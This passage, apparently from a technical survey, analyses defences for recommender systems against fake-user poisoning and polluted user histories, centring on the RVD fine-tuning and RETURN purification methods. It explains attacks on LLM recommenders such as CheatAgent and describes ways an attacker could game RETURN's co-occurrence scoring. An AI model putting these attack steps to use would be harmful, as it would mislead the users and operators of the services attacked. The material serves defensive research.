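Both theorems need a convex loss. Xu and colleagues call this reasonable because recommendation models are usually designed with one, but their own experiments include two counterexamples, matrix factorisation and AutoRec. Koren and colleagues state that the matrix factorisation loss is not convex when the user and item embeddings are both unknown, and Sedhain and colleagues name non-convexity as a challenge in training AutoRec.

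The loss is not bowl-shaped, as a small example shows. Suppose one user has rated one item 4, and each embedding is a single number. The pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both predict the rating perfectly, but their midpoint, (0, 0), predicts 0 and has a squared error of 16. A bowl-shaped loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

An operator could avoid this problem by freezing the user embeddings and fine-tuning only the item embeddings, as in the worked example. The loss is then quadratic, and a small penalty makes it strongly convex. Fine-tuning would therefore approach the best item embeddings for the neighbours from any starting point, even though the original training was not convex.

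This convergence is still a much weaker guarantee than removing an attack. The theorem compares the fine-tuned model with the best possible model for the k accounts that remain. It has no term for the number of fakes and no condition on which accounts remain, so it holds even if all k are fake. If three fakes replace the three neighbours in the worked example and each gives the promoted item 5 stars, the theorem still holds, but the model converges towards what the attacker wants. One step now raises the item's score for the user from 3 to 3.74, and further steps take it close to 5.

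*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proved a closely related theorem that does guarantee removal, using the same γ and the same minimum for T. The theorem assumes that someone names each record to delete and that the data set never shrinks below half its original size. The system also adds random noise to the parameters before releasing them. This noise masks the small distance that remains, so an observer can't reliably distinguish the released model from one retrained without the deleted records.

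RVD works without a list and adds no noise. On ML-1M it would keep 12 of about 6,220 accounts, setting aside nearly all the honest users along with the fakes. If one of the 12 is fake, fine-tuning teaches the model that account's false rating again. Schoepf and Foster describe the same problem on a larger scale for retraining with undetected poison. Guaranteeing removal would also require an assumption about how many neighbours are honest and a proof that their ratings return the promoted item to its normal exposure.

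### Choosing the number of neighbours

Xu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a larger k makes it easier to unlearn the fakes, because log(n/k) shrinks as k grows. The effect is small even in theory, since going from 12 to 24 neighbours on ML-1M lowers the bound by about a fifth.

It also comes from a loose step in the proof, which adds up thousands of separate deletions and so greatly overstates how far the lowest point can move. Under the theorem's assumptions, the slope of the neighbours' loss is never more than L, and it grows by at least m for each unit of distance from the lowest point. The lowest point for all accounts therefore cannot be more than L/m from the lowest point for the neighbours. The proof allows 12.5 times that distance when k is 12. With the tighter limit, the bound no longer depends on k, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a large k.

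A better reason to use more neighbours is that the share of fake accounts among them varies less. If fakes make up 3 per cent of accounts and are spread evenly among real users, their average share of the neighbours is the same for every group size k. But the chance that they make up at least a quarter of the neighbours is about 11 per cent with k = 4 and less than 0.5 per cent with k = 12. A larger group also makes the correction depend less on the tastes of two or three people.

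As k grows further, the neighbours have less in common with the user. Even if the fake accounts are clustered apart from real users, a large enough neighbourhood will include some of them. When k includes every account, fine-tuning is just more training on the poisoned data, so there is no reason to expect the promoted item to fall in the rankings. A larger k also does little for honest niche items when unrated items count as 0, because one rating of 5 among 100 neighbours is outnumbered by 99 zeros.

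Xu, Wu and Lian used between 7 and 900 neighbours, depending on the model and the data set. For matrix factorisation they used 12 on ML-1M but 650 on FilmTrust, a film data set with only 796 real users. About four fifths of all accounts on FilmTrust therefore count as neighbours, so a scarcity of fakes close to the user can hardly explain any protection RVD gives there.

An operator can't choose k by watching the target hit ratio, because the operator doesn't know which item is the target. The operator can instead copy the data, add simulated fake users that promote a known item, train a test model on the result and compare several values of k. Xu, Wu and Lian used the same k against all seven attacks for each model and data set, and found that moderate changes in k usually mattered little. The simulated fakes should include some close to real users and some far away, since a large k is riskier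 when the fakes form a cluster and a very small k is riskier when they are spread evenly.

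## What the experiments on neighbour fine-tuning found

All the published evidence on RVD comes from experiments by Xu and colleagues, whose paper dates from September 2023. The paper carries a 2024 conference copyright notice, but in January 2026 the dblp page for its first author, Yichang Xu, still listed it only as a preprint. There appear to be no replications, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used RVD as a comparison. *Defending Collaborative Filtering Recommenders via Adversarial Robustness Based Edge Reweighting* (Wang, 2024) deals with a similar weakness in a different way, by changing the weights of links between users.

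### Data, attacks and settings

Xu and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of four base models and four data sets, for a total of 112 combinations. Each attack used about 3 per cent fake users to promote five unpopular items that had been in no user's top 50 (top 500 on Yelp).

Two of the base models, AutoRec and CDAE, are autoencoders. CDAE learns to restore ratings deleted from a user's row. The others are matrix factorisation (MF) and NSVD, a variant of MF that builds each user's embedding from the items they have rated. The last four columns of the table show k, the number of neighbours RVD used with each model.

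| Data set | Users | Items | Ratings | AutoRec | CDAE | MF | NSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| ML-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 70 |
| FilmTrust | 796 | 2,011 | 30,880 | 12 | 12 | 650 | 7 |
| Yelp | 14,575 | 25,602 | 555,374 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 900 |

The tests included the random, average and AUSH attacks, two optimised attacks (PGA and TNA), and two that blend users' ratings (MixRand and MixInf). MixInf makes many blends and keeps those with the largest estimated effect on the recommender.

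### Results for matrix factorisation

With matrix factorisation, the outcome ranged from almost complete success to almost none. The table shows the target hit ratio without and with RVD.

| Attack | ML-1M | ML-100K | FilmTrust | Yelp (doubtful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.976 → 0.004 | 0.950 → 0.011 | 0.690 → 0.108 | 0.975 → 0.185 |
| Average | 0.998 → 0.001 | 0.996 → 0.018 | 0.565 → 0.136 | 0.163 → 0.179 |
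| AUSH | 0.999 → 0.011 | 0.994 → 0.069 | 0.864 → 0.362 | 0.836 → 0.162 |
| PGA | 0.928 → 0.004 | 0.994 → 0.032 | 0.542 → 0.128 | 0.954 → 0.148 |
| TNA | 0.998 → 0.002 | 0.995 → 0.012 | 0.869 → 0.849 | 0.982 → 0.170 |
| MixInf | 1.000 → 0.564 | 0.998 → 0.294 | 0.886 → 0.873 | 0.965 → 0.198 |
| MixRand | 1.000 → 0.042 | 0.997 → 0.202 | 0.900 → 0.891 | 0.975 → 0.170 |

On ML-1M, RVD removed the promoted films from nearly all lists under six of the seven attacks, but under MixInf the average promoted film still reached 56 per cent of eligible users. On FilmTrust, RVD made almost no difference to TNA, MixInf or MixRand.

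The two blending attacks come from *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* (2023) by Wu, Lian and colleagues, who designed the fake profiles to go unnoticed and call them "quasi-real". Wu and Lian also co-wrote the RVD paper. A blend of two people's ratings probably gets an embedding close to those of real users, so more of these fakes may end up among the neighbours, where RVD trains on their false ratings again. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the neighbours were fake, which would test this explanation.

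The large k is another problem on FilmTrust. For each request, RVD trains on about four fifths of all accounts, so it avoids the roughly two dozen fakes only if all of them are in the remaining fifth.

The Yelp column is doubtful because its seven results with RVD are identical, in the same order, to the accuracy figures for undefended matrix factorisation on ML-100K. At least one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error. The paper's text says that RVD brought the ratio on Yelp down to about 0.17, but the researchers may have taken that figure from the same row. It is therefore unclear whether RVD made the average attack on Yelp slightly worse, as the rise from 0.163 to 0.179 suggests.

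### Comparison with robust training

Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks against matrix factorisation trained with three robust methods, APR, LTSMF and RMF, and concluded that RVD does significantly better in most cases. RVD had the lowest target hit ratio in 15 of the 28 tests, or 10 of 21 excluding those on Yelp.

An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect should compare the methods by their worst results. By that measure, RMF did better than RVD on all three reliable data sets, though only slightly on FilmTrust.

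| Highest target hit ratio under any attack | No defence | APR | LTSMF | RMF | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.564 |
| ML-100K | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.399 | 0.026 | 0.294 |
| FilmTrust | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.865 | 0.891 |
| Yelp (RVD figure doubtful) | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.575 | 0.198 |

LTSMF also did far better than RVD in two of the Yelp tests, with ratios of 0.009 under the random attack and 0.011 under the average attack. But its ratio was above 0.9 under four of the other five attacks.

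Small differences between the methods mean little, because Xu and colleagues report one figure per combination, without repeated runs or a measure of spread. Many of the LTSMF figures are very close to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each figure is an average over five targets, so each target seems to have reached either nearly everyone or nearly no one, and the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 may come from a single film.

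The results for APR, a rival method, can also depend on the dataset. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) reports repeated tests of APR with matrix factorisation and 1 per cent fake users. Under the random attack, APR cut the average target's exposure from 0.035 to 0.012 per cent of users on a set of business reviews. On a set of location check-ins, exposure was 0.148 per cent without APR and 0.201 per cent with it, although those results varied a lot between runs.

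The comparison also leaves out a defence that Wu and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper. This defence adds simulated users to the training data, choosing them to reduce the model's error rather than to promote an item.

An operator who can retrain can also run RVD on top of a robustly trained model. According to Xu and colleagues, adding RVD to RMF lowered the target hit ratio in every case. Under AUSH on ML-100K, for example, the ratio fell from 0.025 to 0. Adding RVD to LTSMF helped in most cases but not all, and the researchers suggest that LTSMF's trimming makes the loss less convex and the fakes' influence harder to remove. Neither combination reduced accuracy much.

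### Results for the other base models

RVD was most dependable with AutoRec. On Yelp, every attack gave the targets a ratio of 1.000 against the undefended model, and RVD reduced it to 0.002 or less. Across all 28 AutoRec tests, the highest ratio after RVD was 0.137.

With CDAE, RVD worked well on ML-1M, where the ratio fell from 1.000 to at most 0.128. But on Yelp the ratio was still 0.919 under MixInf and 0.810 under MixRand. RVD failed similarly with NSVD on Yelp, where the ratio under MixRand fell only from 0.883 to 0.743. Xu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders are generally easier to defend because they may represent users better, but the CDAE results on Yelp don't fit that.

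RVD lowered the target hit ratio in all 105 combinations that remain after excluding the seven doubtful figures. The ratio ended below 0.05 in 50 of them and above 0.5 in seven. Six of those seven failures involved MixInf or MixRand, and the other was TNA on FilmTrust.

### Accuracy with and without RVD

To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues held back one item per user and counted how often the top 50 (or 500) recommendations included it. The table shows their figures averaged over the seven attacks, first without RVD and then with it.

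| Base model | ML-100K | ML-1M | FilmTrust | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRec | 0.215 → 0.319 | 0.047 → 0.119 | 0.844 → 0.851 | 0.205 → 0.237 |
| CDAE | 0.166 → 0.215 | 0.054 → 0.060 | 0.858 → 0.845 | 0.209 → 0.199 |
| MF | 0.173 (doubtful) → 0.212 | 0.072 → 0.089 | 0.852 → 0.832 | 0.312 → 0.320 |
| NSVD | 0.317 → 0.389 | 0.155 → 0.139 | 0.864 → 0.833 | 0.405 → 0.394 |

Accuracy rose in ten of the sixteen pairs and fell in six. On ML-1M under AUSH, for instance, RVD raised AutoRec's accuracy from 0.058 to 0.121 but reduced NSVD's from 0.154 to 0.138.

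Xu and colleagues suggest that RVD's gains may come from removing the influence of false data and from fitting the model more closely to the user's neighbourhood. Removing false data is unlikely to explain a doubling. In the SemanticShield experiments, which used fewer fakes, attacks on ML-1M lowered a similar measure by only about 0.3 percentage points. That recommender also found the held-back film for about 35 per cent of users, while Xu and colleagues' undefended models averaged between 5 and 15 per cent. The two studies prepared their data differently, but the gap suggests that Xu and colleagues started from weak models, which any further training might improve.

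The paper reports no test of RVD on a model that nobody has attacked. Such a test would separate the two explanations and show how RVD affects recommendations when there is no attack.

It also does not measure what happens to honest niche items, which RVD may push down along with the promoted ones. The target hit ratio cannot show this, because all the targets started at 0 and a lower figure always counts as better. On ML-1M, a system that recommended the 50 most-rated films to everybody would also score 0, since the average film has 270 ratings and 180 fake ones would not bring an obscure film near the top 50. Accuracy is not much help either, because popular items have more ratings and are therefore held out for testing more often. A defence that favoured popular items could do well on both measures.

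### How severe the attacks were

The attacks in these tests were extremely effective before RVD acted, but other researchers have not always found the same. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) reports averages over 30 runs with a similar design that used matrix factorisation, 3 per cent fake users, five unpopular targets and the top 50. When the attacker knew all the data, the average attack on ML-1M reached 0.954, close to the 0.998 that Xu and colleagues found. On FilmTrust it reached only 0.003, compared with their 0.565.

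The gap is wider in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which used ML-1M with 1 per cent fake users and lists of 20. Its tests of BPR, a matrix factorisation model, counted only five-star ratings as positive. Before any attack, 2.94 per cent of users had at least one target in their list. The figure was between 2.96 and 3.15 per cent after the random, PGA and AUSH attacks, and 4.48 per cent after the strongest attack in the paper.

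Fewer fakes and shorter lists account for some of this, but the training loss may matter more. BPR trains a model to rank the items a user liked above items the user didn't, so thousands of honest users who ignored the target lower its score. A model fitted only to known ratings learns about an obscure target almost entirely from the fakes. An operator whose recommender learns from clicks may therefore face much weaker promotion than in the RVD tests, and no experiment shows whether RVD can remove this weaker promotion without doing more harm than the attack.

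In another respect the tests were too easy, because none of the seven attacks took RVD into account. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* shows how much this can matter for a different defence, one that trains three models together. On ML-1M, that defence cut the target hit ratio under TNA from 0.949 to 0.029, but an attack designed around it still achieved a ratio of 0.864.

### Setting k without knowing the attack

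Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose k for each model and data set. If they picked the value that worked best against the same seven attacks, the results are better than an operator could expect. The best value also differs between models. On FilmTrust, it was 7 for NSVD and 650 for matrix factorisation.

It is risky for an operator to tune k with fake users that simulate only one kind of attack. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, a detector trained on simulated random attacks cut the exposure from a random attack on one model from 0.234 to 0.099 per cent of users. Under a bandwagon attack, however, exposure was higher with the detector (0.710 per cent) than without it (0.639 per cent). An operator who tuned RVD on ML-1M against the random attack alone could make the same mistake, because k = 12 leaves a ratio of 0.004 under that attack but 0.564 under MixInf.

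For each candidate k, the operator would need to measure:

- **Exposure of the simulated targets** under several attacks, including one that blends real users' ratings. At least one attack should play no part in choosing k, so that it can serve as a final check.
- **Recovery of a moderately popular target.** Its exposure should return to the level before the attack, not to 0.
- **Exposure of honest niche items** on a copy without fake users, with RVD on and off.
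- **Accuracy on that same clean copy**, again with RVD on and off.
- **The share of simulated fakes among the neighbours**, which helps to show whether a failure comes from the choice of neighbours or from the fine-tuning itself.

The operator can first rule out every k that harms honest items or accuracy more than the service can accept, then choose the remaining k with the lowest exposure under the worst attack. Each test needs repeating with new targets, because with only five targets a single item can change the result by 0.2.

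## Cleaning a user's history before the model reads it

A model trained only on honest data can still give manipulated recommendations if the user history it reads at request time is polluted. Retraining on clean data doesn't prevent this, although training on deliberately altered histories can make a model less sensitive to such changes. History purification repairs the history without changing the model.

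### How a few items can mislead a sound model

Suppose a shopper has bought a skirt and heels, and an attacker inserts a tie between them in the purchase history. The history no longer makes clear whether the shopper wants women's or men's clothes, so the model may recommend a suit. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce RETURN, a method for cleaning histories at inference time.

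Attackers can plant items in a user's history in several ways. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, mention malware and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. Ning, Fan and Li add clickbait, where a seller uses an enticing picture to draw clicks from people with no real interest in the product.

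Random items do little damage. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CheatAgent*, attacked P5, an LLM recommender that represents each item by a number. They measured the hit rate at 5, which is the share of users whose actual next item appears in the top five recommendations. On ML-1M, three random films in each history lowered it only from 0.2116 to 0.2051. Their attack, CheatAgent, searches for more harmful insertions:

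1. It masks parts of the input one after another and measures how much each change hurts the prediction.
2. A second language model proposes insertions next to the parts that matter most.
3. CheatAgent tries the proposals on the recommender, keeps the most harmful and uses the results to improve later proposals.

This lowered the hit rate to 0.0614. When CheatAgent made its insertions at random positions, the hit rate was 0.1336, so position matters as well as the choice of item.

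Few attackers could run CheatAgent, because it needs the recommender's output probabilities and measures damage using the item the user chose next, which a real attacker would have to guess. It also makes recommendations worse in general rather than promoting a target item. Yue and colleagues studied an attack that makes a target item more likely to be recommended by replacing a few items in a user's history with similar ones. They also proposed two training methods that reduced the effect of such attacks by more than half on several data sets, but both require retraining the model.

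### How RETURN finds and repairs suspicious items

RETURN compares each history with a record of what other users interacted with. In the experiments this record was the training set, but Ning, Fan and Li suggest that operators could also use public data from sites such as Amazon. The method has five steps:

1. For every pair of items, count how often both appear in the same history at each distance, or gap. Consecutive items have a gap of 1. Gaps matter because people often buy a phone case straight after a phone, but rarely a sofa.
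2. Give each item in the user's history a score, A, which measures how often it appears with the other items at these gaps.
3. Draw a whole number n from a bell curve with mean 3.5 and variance 0.5, which usually gives 3 or 4. Select the n items with the lowest scores.
4. Delete a selected item if its score is 0. Otherwise, replace it with an item that fits the rest of the history better.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get ten cleaned versions, run the recommender on each, and let the results vote on the final list.

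Let C(i, j, g) be the number of times items i and j appear together at gap g. The score of item i is

A(i) = Σ C(i, j, g) / Σ C(i, z, g).

The first sum runs over every other item j in the history, where g is the gap between i and j. The sum in the denominator runs over all items z in the catalogue, so each term is the share of item i's recorded pairs at gap g that include item j.

For example, take the history skirt, tie, heels, with these invented counts:

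| Pair | Gap | Times together | All pairs of the first item at this gap | All pairs of the second item at this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skirt and tie | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tie and heels | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Skirt and heels | 2 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The scores are:

- A(skirt) = 0 + 300/1,000 = 0.30
- A(tie) = 0 + 10/2,000 = 0.005
- A(heels) = 10/1,000 + 300/1,200 = 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26

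If RETURN cleans one item, it selects the tie. It replaces the tie because the score is low but not 0. Without the ten records of ties next to heels, the score would be 0 and RETURN would delete the tie.

To replace the tie, RETURN looks for items that often appear next to skirts and heels, giving more weight to whichever of the two has the higher score. Suppose blouses make up 20 per cent of the skirt's pairs at gap 1 and 5 per cent of the heels' pairs. A blouse then gets 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.073. If handbags make up 10 and 15 per cent of those pairs, a handbag gets 0.069, so RETURN replaces the tie with a blouse.

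The planted tie also affects the scores of the genuine items. The skirt and heels were consecutive before the attack, but the tie now separates them, so RETURN looks up how often they appear at gap 2. Several planted items can push genuine ones further apart, to gaps where the record contains few such pairs.

In the published procedure, the ten versions differ only in n, so most of them are duplicates. Instead of making ten model calls per request, an operator could run the model once for each distinct version and weight its vote by the number of duplicates.

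### Tests against CheatAgent

Ning, Fan and Li tested RETURN on P5 with data from ML-1M, the music service LastFM and the shopping site Taobao. CheatAgent inserted three items into each test history. The table shows the hit rate at 5.

| History given to P5 | ML-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2116 | 0.0404 | 0.1420 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.0646 | 0.0138 | 0.0863 |
| RETURN | 0.1384 | 0.0266 | 0.1124 |
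| Perplexity filter | 0.1303 | 0.0183 | 0.0935 |
| Random deletion | 0.0969 | 0.0220 | 0.0886 |
| Random deletion with a vote | 0.0924 | 0.0220 | 0.0855 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.0627 | 0.0183 | 0.0811 |
| Safety instruction | 0.0624 | 0.0119 | 0.0867 |
| Examples from other users | 0.0546 | 0.0174 | 0.0557 |
| Retokenising | 0.0093 | 0.0046 | 0.0016 |

RETURN recovered about half of the lost hit rate on each data set. The perplexity filter, which deletes the three items to which a language model assigns the lowest probability in context, recovered 45 per cent on ML-1M but only 17 per cent on LastFM and 13 per cent on Taobao.

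These results are for one way of numbering P5's items. When the items had random numbers, RETURN did better on ML-1M, raising the hit rate from 0.0421 to 0.0929, compared with 0.1058 for clean histories. On Taobao it again recovered about half of the loss.

Random deletion removes three items without checking which were planted. If a history of 20 items contains three planted ones, it misses all three about 60 per cent of the time. It still helped on every data set, perhaps because CheatAgent chooses its insertions to suit the exact history, so any change weakens them. Taking a vote over ten randomly shortened histories improved the hit rate at 10 but not the hit rate at 5.

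The other four methods come from research on protecting chatbots, and most of them don't suit a recommender that reads item numbers. A language model that paraphrases the prompt has no information about what "item_4045" stands for, so it can't be used to check whether the item belongs there. Retokenising splits text into different fragments to disrupt an attack, but it also breaks up the item numbers, which did far more damage than CheatAgent itself.

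The safety instruction tells the model to filter out noise in the history. It had almost no effect, probably because P5 has learned to complete a fixed kind of prompt rather than follow new instructions. The remaining method adds the histories of five randomly chosen users to the prompt as examples. P5 may treat some items in those histories as evidence of the current user's tastes, which would explain why the hit rate usually fell.

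Ning, Fan and Li also tested TALLRec, an LLM recommender that reads film titles and predicts whether the user will like a given film. RETURN improved TALLRec's accuracy under attack as well, but they show this only in a chart.

None of these tests measures whether RETURN can remove a promoted item from the recommendations. CheatAgent doesn't promote any item, so a higher hit rate only shows that the model is better at predicting what users choose next. An operator worried about promotion would have to repeat the tests with a targeted attack and measure the target hit ratio.

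### The small LastFM test set

The LastFM results can be misleading because they come from so few users. The published hit rates are consistent with a test set of about 1,090 people. With randomly numbered items, P5 predicted the next choice of 14 users from clean histories and 11 from attacked ones. Repairing the attacked histories with RETURN raised the number to 15, and the perplexity filter raised it to 19, both higher than with the clean histories. Differences of one to five users are probably due to chance, particularly as Ning, Fan and Li ran each test with one fixed random seed and report no measure of spread.

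Several further tests used only LastFM. RETURN helped at every number of planted items tested, from one to five. With one planted item, successful predictions rose from 20 to 33; with five, they rose from 13 to 23. RETURN also worked against another attack, which uses a language model to generate the insertions, raising successful predictions from 7 to 27. These gains are large enough to suggest a real effect, but they can't show which settings are best.

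The main tests also suited RETURN's default settings, because CheatAgent inserted three items and RETURN usually cleaned three or four. The perplexity filter and random deletion each removed exactly three. A real operator doesn't know how many items, if any, an attacker has planted.

### Which parts of RETURN matter

Ning, Fan and Li repeated the main test with parts of RETURN changed or removed. The table again shows the hit rate at 5 under attack.

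| Version | ML-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0646 | 0.0138 | 0.0863 |
| Full RETURN | 0.1384 | 0.0266 | 0.1124 |
| Random co-occurrence data | 0.0747 | 0.0165 | 0.1008 |
| Deletion only, no replacement | 0.1093 | 0.0248 | 0.1122 |
| One cleaned version, no vote | 0.1185 | 0.0248 | 0.1006 |

On ML-1M, most of RETURN's benefit comes from real co-occurrence data, since it achieved only about 14 per cent of its usual improvement with random data. On Taobao, random data still gave more than half of the usual improvement, so much of the repair there seems to come from disturbing the attacked history and taking a vote rather than from recognising the planted items.

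Replacing items clearly improved on deletion alone on ML-1M but barely did so on Taobao. An operator should therefore test whether replacement is worth the risk, because a wrong replacement gives the model false information about the user, while deletion only loses information.

### The effect on users who were not attacked

RETURN always selects the lowest-scoring items in a history, so if none were planted, it changes three or four genuine ones. Ning, Fan and Li write that RETURN can "almost maintain" recommendation quality for users with unmanipulated histories, but their results on ML-1M and Taobao show a considerable loss.

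| Data set and item numbering | Clean, no defence | Clean, with RETURN | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M, sequential | 0.2116 | 0.1675 | 0.0646 | 0.1384 |
| ML-1M, random | 0.1058 | 0.0944 | 0.0421 | 0.0929 |
| LastFM, sequential | 0.0404 | 0.0376 | 0.0138 | 0.0266 |
| LastFM, random | 0.0128 | 0.0156 | 0.0101 | 0.0138 |
| Taobao, sequential | 0.1420 | 0.1006 (doubtful) | 0.0863 | 0.1124 |
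| Taobao, random | 0.1643 | 0.1239 | 0.1012 | 0.1317 |

With sequential numbering, RETURN lowered the hit rate for unattacked ML-1M users by about a fifth. The Taobao figure is doubtful because its row is identical to the "no vote" row in the previous test, so one of the two is probably a copying error. But RETURN also lowered the hit rate for Taobao users by about a quarter with random numbering, and those results don't have this problem.

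On Taobao, cleaning did better on attacked histories than on clean ones. This can happen because most of the three or four changes in an attacked history are made to planted items, while every change in a clean history affects something the user really chose.

The results give a rough idea of when to run RETURN for everyone. On ML-1M with sequential numbering, RETURN raises the hit rate by 0.0738 for attacked users and lowers it by 0.0441 for unattacked users, so average accuracy improves only if more than 37 per cent of users are under attack. The threshold is 18 per cent on ML-1M with random numbering and 57 per cent on Taobao with random numbering. Few services would have so many polluted histories, though a service might accept some loss of accuracy to protect people from a dangerous product.

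It might be better to clean only items whose scores fall below a threshold, so that most honest histories stay unchanged. Ning, Fan and Li avoided a fixed threshold because they wanted RETURN to handle any number of planted items. But their bell curve also relies on a fixed assumption, that every history has between three and four planted items.

They also pooled the items recommended to unattacked users, with and without RETURN, and found that 87 per cent were common to both sets. This is weak evidence that individual users' recommendations stayed the same, because the pooled set would not change if two users swapped recommendations.

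### Averaging predictions over altered histories

Changing a history doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In test-time augmentation, the operator makes several slightly altered copies of a history, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. In *Data Augmentation as Free Lunch*, Dang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten copies of each history on two sequential recommenders, GRU4Rec and SASRec. On Amazon beauty products, randomly masking items raised GRU4Rec's hit rate at 10 from 0.0376 to 0.0435 and SASRec's from 0.0584 to 0.0603.

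Which items were masked made a large difference. Dang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the items that best represented each user's tastes. Masking those items first lowered the hit rates to 0.0330 and 0.0537, and masking the less important items first gave 0.0348 and 0.0574. Both sets of results were below those for unaltered histories on this data set. Random masking may work better because it produces more varied copies. If so, this is a weakness of RETURN, which selects the same low-scoring items each time.

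In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Li and Zhang (2026) use a small separate network to choose how to alter each user's history. Their method, AdaTTA, raised SASRec's hit rate at 10 on the beauty data to 0.0692, compared with 0.0657 for the best single type of alteration applied to all users. The best choice depended partly on history length. For users with up to 8 items, removing random items raised the hit rate from 0.0553 to 0.0632. For users with more than 20, it lowered the rate from 0.1197 to 0.1153, while inserting related items raised it to 0.1242.

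Both studies aimed to improve accuracy for people with little history, and neither tested an attack. The closest evidence comes from the CheatAgent tests, where random deletion with a vote recovered 19 per cent of the lost hit rate at 5 on ML-1M and none on Taobao. Some alterations could make pollution worse, such as inserting an item related to a planted one, which gives the model more evidence for the false interest.

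### Short histories and unusual tastes

RETURN has little data when a user is new. In a history of five items, each score depends on only four pairs, and changing three or four items leaves only one or two of the user's own choices. The three-item example worked because only the tie changed. With default settings, RETURN would probably have changed all three items.

Unusual but genuine interests cause a similar problem. A shopper who buys skirts for herself and ties for her father has a history that looks just like the attacked one. RETURN would replace the tie with a blouse, and she would see fewer of the products she wants. People with common tastes would rarely notice the defence, while those with rare combinations of interests would keep losing part of their history.

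New items are also at risk, because they have few or no recorded pairs. In one LastFM test, Ning, Fan and Li deleted 15 per cent of the interactions from the co-occurrence data, and the number of successful predictions under attack fell from 29 to 18, close to the 15 without any defence. An operator who relies on an old public data set would have the same problem with items released after the data was collected.

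RETURN also cannot stop some attacks because they change something other than the user's history. For instance, filtering histories makes almost no difference when the attacker alters item content. In *VENOMREC* (2026), the promoted items' exposure was 0.7170 without such a filter and 0.7174 with it.

### Attacks on the co-occurrence data

Random errors in the co-occurrence data seem to do little harm, though an attacker wouldn't add items at random. When Ning, Fan and Li added random items to the recorded histories at rates of 15 and 30 per cent, RETURN did slightly better on LastFM than with the original data.

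Outsiders have manipulated viewing data on real platforms. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, used scripts to visit a target item together with chosen popular items, so that the target appeared under headings such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Using one computer, they promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks. Each appeared, on average, in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. They also demonstrated the attack on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

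RETURN's scoring formula makes the attack easy for obscure items, because it divides by the item's own number of pairs. Suppose a new belt's only recorded pair at gap 1 comes from a fake account that visited it next to a skirt. If the attacker plants the belt between the skirt and heels, its score is 1/1 + 0 = 1, higher than the scores of both genuine items, so RETURN would leave it in place. Requiring a minimum number of pairs before an item can get a high score would make this harder, but it would also make honest new items look suspicious.

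With more effort, an attacker could make RETURN insert the target itself. In the worked example, a blouse replaced the tie because blouses often appear next to skirts. About 265 fake belt-skirt pairs would be enough to make the belt the preferred replacement. RETURN would then add the belt to histories that the attacker never altered.

An attacker can also choose planted items that already fit the history, without altering the co-occurrence data. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines a search for harmful items with an analysis of which items normally go together, so that the polluted history still looks natural. RETURN uses the same signal to find planted items, and nobody appears to have tested RETURN against such an attack.

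### Planted posts that the user really likes

History purification assumes that the planted items don't reflect what the user wants. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) describes an attack on social media feeds in which this assumption doesn't hold. The attacker publishes a series of posts that starts close to the user's interests and gradually moves away from them. The user likes some of the early posts, the system recommends similar ones, and each new like moves the recommendations closer to the attacker's content.

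The simulated feed ranks a post by multiplying two numbers. The first is the similarity between the post and the user's profile. The second is 1 plus the post's average similarity to the last five posts the user liked.

Suppose a normal post has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile and a planted post has 0.6. Without any likes, the normal post ranks higher. If the user has just liked five other planted posts almost identical to this one, the planted post scores about 0.6 × (1 + 1) = 1.2. If the normal post's similarity to those liked posts is 0.48, it scores 0.8 × (1 + 0.48) = 1.18, so the planted post now ranks higher.

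Xing and colleagues ran the attack on 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones in five stages. LLM agents played the users and decided which posts to like. In each run, the agent saw ten posts per round for 400 rounds. Depending on the language model, posts from the final stage first filled half of the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds. With two of the six models, agents were about as likely to like the planted posts as the ordinary ones, so the attack did not need unusually appealing content.

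The experiment has limits. The attacker knew each user's profile, the simulated feed ignored other people's reactions and the age of posts, and real people may not behave like the agents. Xing and colleagues also point out that other kinds of recommender would have different weaknesses.

A history filter would still have trouble with this attack because every like is real and each liked post resembles the ones just before it. RETURN might delete the planted posts because they are too new to have recorded pairs, but it would delete legitimate new posts for the same reason.

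An operator can instead reduce the influence of recent likes on the ranking. In the simulation, posts from the later stages reached the feed sooner when likes had more weight, and somewhat later when the system considered the last 10 or 20 likes instead of the last five. Giving likes less weight or considering more of them would also make the feed slower to respond when a user's interests really change.

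## Screening item text and images before they are scored

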